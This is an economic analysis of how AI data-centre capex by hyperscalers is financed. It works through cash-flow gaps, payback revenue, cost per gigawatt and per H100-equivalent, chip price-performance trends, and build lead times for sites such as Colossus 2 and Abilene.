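Estimates of how much outside money the build-out needs differ mainly in the companies and years they cover. Bank of America's estimate covers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. The bank expects these companies to generate $3.3 trillion of operating cash flow and spend $3.7 trillion on capex from 2026 to 2028, leaving a gap of $400 billion. Extending the period to 2030 narrows the gap to $300 billion, but including dividends, buybacks and acquisitions raises that figure to $800 billion.

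Bank of America nevertheless expects the companies to raise $1.2–1.5 trillion by 2030. The higher figure probably reflects maturing debt and the fact that one company's surplus does not fund another's capex. The narrowing after 2028 depends on cash flow growing faster than capex. Average yearly operating cash flow would have to be 50% higher in 2029 and 2030 than in the previous three years, while average capex would be only about 30% higher.

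*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete Research, a London equity research firm, projects a gap of $600 billion. Between 2025 and 2027, capex at the five largest American spenders rises by $534 billion and operating cash flow by $340 billion, according to figures compiled by Reuters and cited by The Next Web. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at those five companies and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft's $18.6 billion surplus does not yet fit that forecast, although late deliveries lowered its spending in the quarter.

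The 2027 gap between capex and operating cash flow can also be calculated from the budget. The midpoint of 2026 capex guidance for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is $730 billion, and four times their third-quarter operating cash flow is roughly $700 billion. The table shows this gap in 2027 at several growth rates.

| Growth in capex, 2027 | Capex | Gap if cash flow grows 23% | Gap if cash flow grows 10% |
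|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,022bn | $161bn | $252bn |
| 50% | $1,095bn | $234bn | $325bn |
| 60% | $1,168bn | $307bn | $398bn |

Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt directly in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026, according to 许. The gap in 2026 is only about $30 billion, so most of this year's debt must pay for other things, such as Oracle's capex, dividends, maturing bonds and larger reserves. If those needs stay the same, the extra $170 billion of debt in 2027 would raise the gap the companies can cover to about $200 billion. That is enough for capex to grow 40% if cash flow grows 23%. Capex growth of 50% would need about $35 billion more, which is small compared with Alphabet's share sale. If capex grew 60% and cash flow 10%, the companies would need almost $200 billion more from shares, reserves or additional debt.

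### The revenue needed to earn the money back

Outside investors supply money because they expect AI to earn it back. The revenue this requires depends on how long the assets last, what return investors want and how much of the revenue goes on running costs. An investment of K that lasts L years and must return r a year needs a yearly cash income of:

K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

The central AI budget for 2026 is $720 billion, and we assume a required return of 10%. We chose a rate close to Bank of America's cost of equity because operating cash flow, which belongs to shareholders, still pays for most of the capex.

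1. Computing equipment takes two thirds of the budget, or $480 billion. Over a life of five years, it has to bring in 26.4% of its cost each year, which is $127 billion.
2. Buildings and power equipment take the other $240 billion. Over 20 years, they have to bring in 11.7% a year, or $28 billion.
3. Together that is $155 billion a year after running costs. If running costs such as electricity and staff take 40% of revenue, the revenue needed is $155 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $258 billion a year.

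The 40% is an assumption. It is plausible for a cloud company, since Amazon's cloud division keeps 39% of its revenue as operating income even after depreciation.

The equipment's useful life affects the revenue needed more than the required return does. Lowering the return to 5% reduces the revenue needed to $217 billion, while shortening the useful life to three years raises it to $369 billion. FactSet cites rental and second-hand prices as support for the longer lives, since they are holding up even for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago. It also notes that the current compute shortage partly explains these prices, so they could fall if supply caught up.

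Cloud revenue gives a rough idea of whether the $258 billion needed for the 2026 budget is within reach. Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure together took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, 55.7% more than a year earlier. That equals $440 billion a year, up about $157 billion in twelve months. Another year of 55.7% growth would add $245 billion, nearly enough for the 2026 budget. The central 2027 budget of $1,150 billion needs a further $412 billion a year, and a second year of growth at that rate would add $381 billion.

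On these assumptions, the spending pays for itself only if cloud revenue keeps growing by more than 50% a year until late 2028. Cloud revenue is a rough measure of the return, because it includes ordinary storage and computing but excludes neoclouds, Chinese providers and Meta's gains from better advertising. Some of it comes from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which still depend on investors. In the long run, these developers' customers have to pay them enough to cover their cloud bills and all their other costs.

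### Making investment depend on expected returns

The calculations so far test whether a given budget is affordable. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculates the budget itself. In the model, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, compute, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. The planner buys more compute when it expects AI to automate more valuable work. Automation then raises output, which pays for more compute.

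Two costs hold investment back. Compute wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year, so part of the money only replaces old equipment. And expanding quickly raises the price of each addition, because chip factories and their suppliers take years to grow. If x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, *GATE*'s formula implies that each unit costs this many times its ordinary price:

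((1 + a·x)ᵏ − 1) ÷ (k·a·x)

Here a sets how strong the effect is, and k sets how steeply it rises. The model uses values of k above 2. With a = 1 and k = 3, chosen only for illustration, adding 50% to the stock in a year makes each unit 1.58 times as expensive as usual, and adding 100% makes it 2.33 times as expensive. Doubling the purchase therefore takes almost three times the money, which gives the planner a reason to spread purchases over several years.

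In an optional part of the model, the planner is unsure how much compute is needed for automation and revises its beliefs as results come in. The modellers expect a planner facing this uncertainty to invest less than one that knows the future.

*GATE* has no banks, bond ratings or separate companies, so its planner can use the savings of the whole economy. It estimates how much investment would be worthwhile, which can be far more than companies can finance. Its adjustment costs are still useful in a capital ceiling unless the unit cost already includes shortage prices, in which case the estimate would count the same shortage twice.

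### The share of national output

The size of the economy eventually limits the budget. The four largest spenders' capex of $730 billion is about 2.3% of American output, assuming output of roughly $32 trillion, although they spend part of it abroad. US telecommunications investment reached about 1% of output at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000. British railway investment was about 7% of output in 1847, shortly before the investment collapsed.

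If the four companies' capex grew 50% a year and the economy 5% in current prices, the share would be 3.3% in 2027, 4.7% in 2028 and 6.7% in 2029. The 2029 share would be close to the peak of Britain's railway investment, so it is possible, but it would take savings and workers from most other kinds of investment.

Capex is also extreme by corporate standards. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the ratio of capex to depreciation, which compares new investment with the wearing out of old assets, is above its dot-com peak. Alphabet's ratio was about six in the third quarter. Analysts expect the five largest American spenders to account for 52% of capex by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 30% in 2025 and 13% in 2020.

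The financing has been safer than in the dot-com years. In 2021, companies in the index held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak, but they have been spending that cash since. S&P Global says the main risk is that companies will shift from cash to debt before the returns arrive, and the third-quarter results show that this shift has begun.

### Revenue growth or reluctant lenders

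The case for continued growth rests on demand. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity. Microsoft has $677 billion of signed business contracts still to fulfil, 73% more than a year earlier. If such orders turn into cash, operating cash flow will grow faster than Epoch AI's 23%, and the companies will need less outside money for the same capex.

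Lenders have reason to stop funding AI sooner than shareholders, because they receive only interest if it succeeds and still bear much of the loss if it fails, while shareholders' gains have no cap. Demand for this debt has already weakened. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on offer in a recent $25 billion Amazon bond sale, down from 3.2 times in March, and some borrowers postponed sales in July when interest costs jumped. Shareholders have become more cautious too. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public.

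Falling prices are another worry. Bank of America reports that the price of tokens, the small units of text by which AI developers charge, has more than halved for leading models since June as open models have improved. But cheaper tokens do not necessarily mean lower revenue if people use more of them. The number of tokens processed on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, rose almost 17-fold in a year.

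A complete halt in lending is not required for growth to slow. Suppose capex at the four largest spenders grows 50% in 2027, to $1,095 billion, and their operating cash flow grows 23% in both 2027 and 2028. Money from other sources then covers 21% of capex in 2027. Capex in 2028 depends on what happens to that share:

| Share of capex from other sources, 2028 | Amount | Capex | Growth from 2027 |
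|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 36% | $584bn | $1,643bn | 50% |
| Stays at 21% | $288bn | $1,347bn | 23% |
| Falls to zero | $0 | $1,059bn | −3% |

Capex can grow faster than operating cash flow only while the share of capex funded from other sources keeps rising. Once that share levels off, capex and operating cash flow grow at the same rate, even though lenders still supply more money each year. Dividends and buybacks would lower all three capex figures.

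Stock analysts' forecasts imply slower growth than the middle row. They expect the five largest American spenders to invest $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global. If that total covers 2026 through 2030 and spending starts at about $800 billion, the average growth is 14% a year. But analysts have repeatedly raised their forecasts, and Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. For 2028, growth of 20–25% is a reasonable central assumption. Growth of 50% would require either much faster growth in AI revenue or about twice as much lending as in the middle row.

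## What a unit of compute costs and how that changes

A growing budget buys more compute only if the unit cost rises more slowly than the budget. If capex grows 50% and each unit of compute costs 20% more, companies get 25% more compute. In 2026, newer chips' better performance per dollar pushed the unit cost down, while much higher memory prices pushed it up.

### The parts of the cost

Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion pays for the servers and the network that connects them, and $14 billion pays for the land, the building and its equipment, and utility works such as substations. In Epoch AI's data centre database, the same two categories cost $26 billion and $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

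A separate model from Epoch AI estimates the yearly cost of a typical American hyperscaler's data centre with one gigawatt of IT power. In the model, GB200 NVL72 racks fill the site, each holding 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Server and network costs come from estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Building costs come from a construction index, with 7–10% added for liquid cooling. The model also includes land, substations and fibre links to other sites, as well as running costs such as electricity, repairs, staff, taxes and water.

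The total cost is $8.5 billion a year, nearly all of it for capital. In the model, capital costs 24 cents a year for each dollar of computing equipment and 13 cents for each dollar of building. At those rates, the database's figures of $26 billion for equipment and $12 billion for buildings give $7.8 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71%, so cheap electricity does little to lower the cost of compute.

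The brokerage Bernstein puts the total cost of data center capacity at $35 billion per gigawatt, or $5.9 million per GB200 rack, according to the Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

| Part | Share of cost | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | $13.7bn |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6bn |
| Ordinary processors and storage | 4–4.5% | $1.5bn |
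| Electrical and mechanical equipment | about a third | about $11.6bn |
| Remainder, presumably mostly the building | about 10% | about $3.6bn |

The electrical and mechanical equipment includes generators and turbines (6% of the total cost), transformers (5%) and backup power supplies (4%). Cooling takes another 4%.

A site that generates its own electricity costs more. Epoch AI's model assumes that all power comes from the grid, and Bernstein's 6% for generators and turbines is only about $2 billion per gigawatt. If the data centre's owner buys the power plant, the unit cost should include the plant's full cost. If an energy company owns the plant and sells the electricity, the data centre pays for the plant through its power bill, so adding it to the unit cost would count it twice.

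### From dollars per gigawatt to dollars per H100-equivalent

The GB200 NVL72 rack is a good test case because Nvidia publishes most of the inputs.

1. **Racks.** Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to the system, puts the rack's power consumption at approximately 120 kilowatts. One gigawatt of server power therefore runs 8,333 racks.
2. **Chips.** At 72 per rack, that is 600,000 chips.
3. **Performance per chip.** Nvidia's specifications list 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for the rack, or 5 quadrillion per chip. SemiAnalysis lists the dense rate as half that, 2.5 quadrillion.
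4. **H100-equivalents per chip.** The H100's dense 16-bit rate is 0.99 quadrillion, so one GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents and a rack as 182.
5. **Unit cost.** The gigawatt holds 1.52 million H100-equivalents. Dividing $44 billion by that number gives about $29,000 each, of which $19,800 pays for computing equipment and $9,200 for everything else.

The result would halve to $14,500 if the higher rate in Nvidia's specifications were compared with the H100's dense rate. For this chip, 8-bit and 16-bit rates give the same result.

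The rack's power is less certain. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* cites analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's estimate of 132 kilowatts. This number might come from the rack's power shelves. According to Nvidia's guide, there are eight shelves of 33 kilowatts each, and half are spares, which leaves 132 kilowatts. If 120 kilowatts is normal consumption and 132 is the peak, the higher figure fits Epoch AI's cost better, since Epoch AI measures server power at peak load. Using it raises the unit cost to $31,900.

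Starting from the price of a rack avoids the problem. Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million per rack, divided by 182 H100-equivalents, gives about $32,400 per H100-equivalent, so a unit cost of around $30,000 is reasonable for Blackwell systems at 2025 prices.

### Comparing published costs per gigawatt

Published figures for the cost of an AI data centre range from $25 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives $25–30 billion for one that runs inference, at September 2025 costs and without custom chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a site with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, to cost up to $47 billion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang puts the cost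 at $50–60 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, puts it at $80 billion.

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources measure different kinds of power. At $5.9 million per rack, Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt would buy about 5,930 racks, or one for every 169 kilowatts. Each rack draws far less than that, so Bernstein's gigawatt must include cooling and other overhead.

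For hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI lowers its ratio of site power to IT power from 1.4 to 1.2. The cost per gigawatt of server power is therefore 1.37–1.60 times the cost per gigawatt of site power.

| Estimate | Published cost per gigawatt | Chips | Cost per gigawatt of server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | $25–30bn | GPUs, 2025 | $34–48bn |
| Bernstein | $35bn | GB200 | $45–49bn |
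| Epoch AI's database | $38bn | Any | $43bn |
| Foxconn | Up to $47bn | Vera Rubin | Up to $64–75bn |
| Huang | $50–60bn | Not stated | Unclear |
| Krishna | $80bn | Not stated | Unclear |

The Bernstein row uses Bernstein's price per rack and a rack power of 120–132 kilowatts. After conversion, the first three estimates are close to one another.

Foxconn's row assumes that its gigawatt is also whole-site power, and two other figures support this. The first is the yearly electricity bill. Foxconn expects to pay $1.3 billion, the same as Bernstein's figure for a site that draws one gigawatt all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The second is the price of the racks. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* lists 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total. But Huang told investors that Nvidia could earn about $40 billion per gigawatt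 from Vera Rubin, according to *英伟达电话会* (鲍, 2026), and Nvidia can hardly earn more than the racks cost. Per gigawatt of server power, though, Foxconn's racks would cost $44–52 billion, which is more than Nvidia's $40 billion.

The chip generation explains most of the remaining gap. Huang put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at about $18 billion for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and $25 billion for Grace Blackwell. The $40 billion for Vera Rubin is 60% more than the Grace Blackwell figure. Bernstein thought Nvidia had already allowed for these more expensive generations in its $50–60 billion figure. Some of the difference between Nvidia's figure and Bernstein's could also come from the definition of a gigawatt, because Bernstein's estimate rises to almost $50 billion when measured by server power.

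Krishna's figure of $80 billion per gigawatt is harder to explain. IT Jungle (2025) had heard $50 billion from others and suggested that the higher figure might include electricity over the life of the chips. But five years of electricity at $1.3 billion a year would cost $6.5 billion, far less than the $30 billion difference. Krishna also said that 20 to 30 gigawatts would take $1.5 trillion, according to Business Chief's *IBM CEO*, which implies only $50–75 billion per gigawatt. He was making a rough argument about returns, and his figure is a poor choice for a compute estimate.

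Compute can get cheaper even when the cost per gigawatt rises. Foxconn's total comes to $13.2 million per Vera Rubin rack, including the rack's share of the site cost, which is 2.24 times Bernstein's cost for a GB200 rack. Vera Rubin therefore lowers the cost per unit of compute if each rack supplies more than about 407 H100-equivalents, or 5.7 per chip in a 72-chip rack. Whether it does can depend on the number format, because recent chips have improved more at low precision than at 16 bits.

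### The trend in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 types of chip. Epoch AI's overview of AI trends still gave the 49% figure in November 2026.

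Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A forecast that applies the average rate to a single year can therefore be far off, depending on how many buyers move to a new chip generation that year.

Capital budgets are in current dollars, so the price trend needs to be as well. Epoch AI puts the growth in chip performance per current dollar at 45% a year, so the price of a given amount of performance falls by about 31% a year.

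The rate also depends on how Epoch AI measures performance. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so faster 4-bit arithmetic counts as better performance. This matters for the GB300, the chip buyers spent the most on in late 2025. Nvidia's specifications give the GB300 rack the same 16-bit and 8-bit rates as the GB200 rack, but a dense 4-bit rate 50% higher. Epoch AI puts performance per dollar at 2.33 times the H100's for the GB300 and 1.76 times for the GB200. The GB300's lead over the GB200 seems to come entirely from 4-bit arithmetic.

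Fitting the same kind of trend to Epoch AI's quarterly table, with the GB300's performance reduced by a third, gives growth of about 40% a year, or 36% in current dollars. That rate is better than the 49% rate for H100-equivalents measured at 16 bits. The 49% rate suits forecasts of AI work that can run at low precision.

Epoch AI's trend covers only chips, which make up between two fifths and half of the unit cost. Its GB200 price works out at about $14,800 per H100-equivalent, compared with a full unit cost of $29,000. The costs of server parts and buildings can follow a different trend.

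Another way to project the full unit cost is to divide the cost per gigawatt by the compute per gigawatt. In its data centre database, Epoch AI assumes the same cost per watt for every generation, because it finds the historical trend in chip cost per watt "almost flat". Energy efficiency improves about 40% a year, so with a constant cost per watt the unit cost falls 29% a year. Nvidia's rising revenue per gigawatt casts doubt on the assumption. If the cost per gigawatt rose 20% in a year, the same gain in efficiency would lower the unit cost by only 14%.

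Construction has become more expensive too. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* puts the cost of a building and its supporting systems at $11.3 million per megawatt of IT power in 2026, up from $7.7 million in 2020, an average increase of 6.6% a year. More efficient chips offset this increase, because each H100-equivalent needs a smaller share of the building.

### Custom chips and supplier margins

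Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, which look much cheaper than Nvidia's in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5bn |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0bn |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3bn |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6bn |

These prices are not directly comparable. Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Google's and Amazon's are what they pay their manufacturing partners. An outside customer would pay more for a TPU, so the lower price is right for estimating what Google's own capex buys but too low for a neocloud that buys TPUs from Google or Broadcom.

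A cut in chip prices lowers the cost of a whole data centre by a smaller percentage. Bernstein assumes a gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, of about 70% for Nvidia and 50% for suppliers of custom chips. A chip that costs $30 to make then sells for $100 at Nvidia's margin and $60 at a custom supplier's, which is 40% less. Since chips make up 39% of the total cost, that price cut lowers the total by about 16%, and the same money buys about 19% more racks. The article also describes 19% as the saving in capex, but that figure is the increase in racks.

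Custom chips have been gaining market share. Epoch AI finds that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. A larger share of custom chips lowers the average cost per unit of compute even if no supplier cuts its prices. An estimate for the whole industry should weight each type of chip by the money spent on it.

### Memory and server prices in 2026

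AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, packaged beside the processor. This high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung, one of the three main producers, expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027.

How much higher memory prices raise the unit cost depends on how chip suppliers adjust their own prices. In Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, roughly $1.1 billion of each gigawatt's cost goes to memory makers. If memory prices doubled and chip suppliers passed on only the extra cost, a gigawatt would cost 3% more. If they raised prices enough to keep a 70% margin, each extra dollar of memory would add $3.33 to the price, and the total would rise by about 10%.

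So far Nvidia has absorbed part of the increase. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October. In August it said that memory prices would reduce the margin to 71–72% in the following quarter, and that price adjustments would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links the new pricing to rising costs.

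Nvidia's guidance gives a rough idea of the price rise. At a margin of 74.8%, production costs are 25.2% of the price. At 71.5%, they are 28.5%, so costs would have risen 13% if prices had stayed the same. Nvidia expects a margin of 72–73% after the price rise. Reaching that would take an average increase of about 4% if production costs rise no further, or about 24% if they first rise another 20%. These figures are approximate because a change in the mix of products could also move the margin.

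Buyers have already raised their budgets to cover higher prices. In April, Meta added $10 billion to both ends of its 2026 capex forecast. The company attributed the increase to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", additional data centre costs, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). More than half of the increase therefore buys no extra equipment.

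TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, mainly because of higher expected prices for complete systems, shortages that push up quotes for components, and suppliers that demand prepayment to guarantee deliveries (金融界, *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元*, 2026).

### Splitting budget growth into price and quantity

A budget is a price multiplied by a quantity, so its growth splits in the same way:

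new budget ÷ old budget = (new price ÷ old price) × (new quantity ÷ old quantity)

Microsoft's April guidance of $190 billion for 2026 provides an example. Without the $25 billion due to higher component prices, the same purchases would have cost $165 billion, so the average price rose by about 15%. Yahoo Finance puts Microsoft's annual rate of capex in January at about $150 billion. From that starting point:

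- the budget grew 27%, from $150 billion to $190 billion
- the quantity grew 10%, from $150 billion to $165 billion at the old prices
- the price grew 15%, from $165 billion to $190 billion for the same purchases

Higher prices therefore account for $25 billion of the $40 billion increase. Valuing the extra equipment at the new prices instead would lower the price effect to about $23 billion.

The 15% is an average across buildings and equipment. If about two thirds of the budget went to servers and other short-lived equipment, and only their prices rose, those prices rose by about 25%. The 25% rate is the one to use when dividing Microsoft's server spending by a unit cost for servers, while the 15% rate applies to the whole budget.

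The same method gives an upper limit on how much prices contributed to TrendForce's revision. Raising the growth forecast from 50% to 60% adds about $96 billion to the 2027 budget, given a 2026 base of $957 billion. If higher prices account for all of that, the same purchases cost 6.7% more than TrendForce had previously assumed. The full rise in prices from 2026 to 2027 could be larger, because the earlier forecast may already have included some increase.

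Some of the $96 billion comes from prepayments rather than from price or quantity. Companies would otherwise have spent this money later, so prepayments raise the 2027 budget and reduce a later one. If the accounts show the prepayments, an analyst should move them to the year of delivery.

A price comparison must use the same equipment in both years. A Vera Rubin rack costs far more than a GB200 rack, but much of the difference pays for better performance. Treating it all as inflation would understate the compute that a budget buys. The change in the unit cost combines both effects:

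change in cost per H100-equivalent = price change for the same equipment ÷ gain in compute per dollar at unchanged prices

Suppose the AI budget grows 60%, from $720 billion in 2026 to $1,150 billion in 2027, as in the central case, and the same equipment becomes 15% more expensive. The larger budget then buys only 39% more of that equipment. If new chips also supply 30% more compute per dollar at unchanged prices, the compute purchased grows 81%. Epoch AI's measured trend already reflects the prices buyers paid, so subtracting inflation from it would count price changes twice. But its data end in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices, so an estimate for 2026 or 2027 still needs an adjustment for any price increase beyond the usual pace.

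### Costs in China and the United States

Data centres are cheaper to build in China than in the United States, but they provide less compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares 400-megawatt sites in the two countries. Construction costs about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, so a Chinese owner saves $1.6 billion per site.

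The American site holds 2,154 GB200 racks at $2.6 million each. The Chinese site uses Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which costs $8 million per system and draws about 600 kilowatts, so only 520 fit. ChinaTalk estimates usable compute from each system's memory speed, because chips are often idle while data loads from memory.

| 400-megawatt site | Construction and hardware | Usable compute (quadrillion operations per second) | Cost per unit, US = 1 |
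|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GB200 | $9.6bn | 248,000 | 1 |
| China, CloudMatrix 384 | $6.6bn | 128,000 | 1.33 |
| China, Nvidia H200 | $16.2bn | 227,000 | 1.85 |

In ChinaTalk's figures, a site using the H200, an older Nvidia chip, costs 85% more per unit of compute than one using Huawei's systems. This does not support ChinaTalk's conclusion that the two would give China a similar amount of compute per dollar. The 85% figure is based on an assumed price of $450,000 for a server with eight chips. At ChinaTalk's lowest price, $322,500, the H200 site would still cost about 42% more per unit. Buying H200s would help China mainly because Huawei can make only a limited number of systems.

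All three totals leave out some networking, and ChinaTalk estimates a margin of error of about 10% for the GB200 and Huawei prices. A reasonable starting assumption for a global estimate is that a dollar spent on Huawei systems in China buys about three quarters as much compute as one spent on GB200 systems in the United States.

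## From money spent to compute in service

Only part of a year's capex adds to the compute in service that year. Some of the money pays for buildings that will open in a later year, and some of the equipment only replaces retired machines. An estimate based on capital spending therefore has to track when new equipment enters service and when old equipment leaves it.

### From deposit to first use

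Amazon spends on buildings and servers at different times. According to Statementdog's transcript of the July earnings call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Andy Jassy said that spending on a data centre starts two years before servers can go in. Amazon typically buys the servers and network equipment "a few months" before using them. It puts the gap between paying for a component and billing customers at 6 to 24 months, and expects to earn money from much of its cloud division's 2026 capex in 2027 and 2028.

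The longest waits are for power equipment. Quartz (2026) gives average lead times of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect generators to the grid. Gas turbines can take up to seven years. A company that pays a deposit on a turbine can therefore report the payment years before the turbine powers any chips.

Estimates of how long a data center takes to build depend on the starting point. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months for a typical build, while Quartz gives 18 to 36 months for site selection, construction and commissioning. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is on for interior work, racks and network connections. It also assumes one quarter between the sale of chips and their deployment.

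| Stage | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Ordering large transformers | About 2.5 years |
| Ordering gas turbines | Up to 7 years |
| Construction | 12–18 months |
| From finished roof to first operation | About 5 months |
| From buying servers to using them | About 3 months |

These stages overlap, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of their durations. But compute enters service only when the slowest item arrives, so one late transformer can leave a finished building full of servers idle.

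### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date when each large American site starts construction, when it first operates, and when the whole facility reaches one gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that build times at gigawatt scale "can be 2 years or less". It relied partly on forecasts because the first gigawatt sites were not due until 2026.

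Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI is building in Memphis, had the most ambitious schedule, with a target of reaching one gigawatt in 12 months. Epoch AI lists it with no compute in February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit) in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026, and expected 1.1 million in July 2026. One gigawatt of facility power runs about 950,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips, so the site had about 0.6 gigawatts in April. On that schedule, it would pass one gigawatt about 16 months after February 2025, which is still very fast but about four months behind the target.

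Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin took longer. It broke ground in September 2023, according to *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026), and Epoch AI's data show its first compute appearing between January and April 2026, about two and a half years later. Microsoft had paused construction of the second phase in January 2025.

Large sites open in stages. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026, with about a million due in November. An estimate that excluded the site until it reached a gigawatt would miss half a million H100-equivalents that were already running.

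### Whether larger build-outs take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in an AI developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI model. It argued that these longer lead times would slow the growth of compute.

The argument is that investors who are unsure whether more compute will pay off prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the revenue from each before funding the next. They can't check that revenue until a model is deployed, and each step takes longer than the last because it needs things that are slower to build.

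| Investment in compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30m | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30m–1bn | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3bn | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30bn | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30bn | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300bn | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and lengthens the lead time by about four and a half years, or roughly a year per step.

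Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so if each step's extra year counted once, the delay would be less than two years. Epoch AI gets five years by letting the delays accumulate, presumably because each step has to wait for the results of the one before. More than half of the delay therefore depends on investors waiting for those results.

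So far investors have not delayed much. The computing power of chips sold has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Amazon says it already has customer commitments for a substantial portion of its cloud division's 2026 capex. Amazon sells most of its new AI capacity on contracts of at least five years. These contracts give investors evidence of demand before a data center opens, but their value depends on the customer's ability to pay.

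A developer can also use many sites at once. Building ten one-gigawatt data centres need not take longer than building one if there are enough workers and equipment, and renting an existing site avoids construction altogether. Anthropic, for example, now uses the original Colossus, which opened in 2024. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in June 2026 it projected that the site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

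Satellite data on construction also count against the argument. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined 138 American projects scheduled to open in 2025. Median build times had fallen by five months, and large sites often finished as quickly as smaller ones. Meta set the record by installing chips in climate-controlled tents before the permanent buildings were ready, though its average across 11 projects was slower than the industry's. SynMax sells this kind of tracking, and its result covers only projects that broke ground. Unlike Epoch AI's lead time, it excludes the time spent getting permits and power.

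xAI's fast builds are more ambiguous than they look. The company finished the original Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Colossus 2 was due to reach 11 times that compute after about 16 months, which is 12 months longer and close to Epoch AI's rule. The two sites show that a determined company can build much faster than usual at a given size, but not that size has stopped mattering.

Suppliers could lengthen lead times further. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that $2 trillion of AI capex a year would require new factories for parts such as copper wire, turbines and transformers. At normal profit margins, those factories are worth building only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

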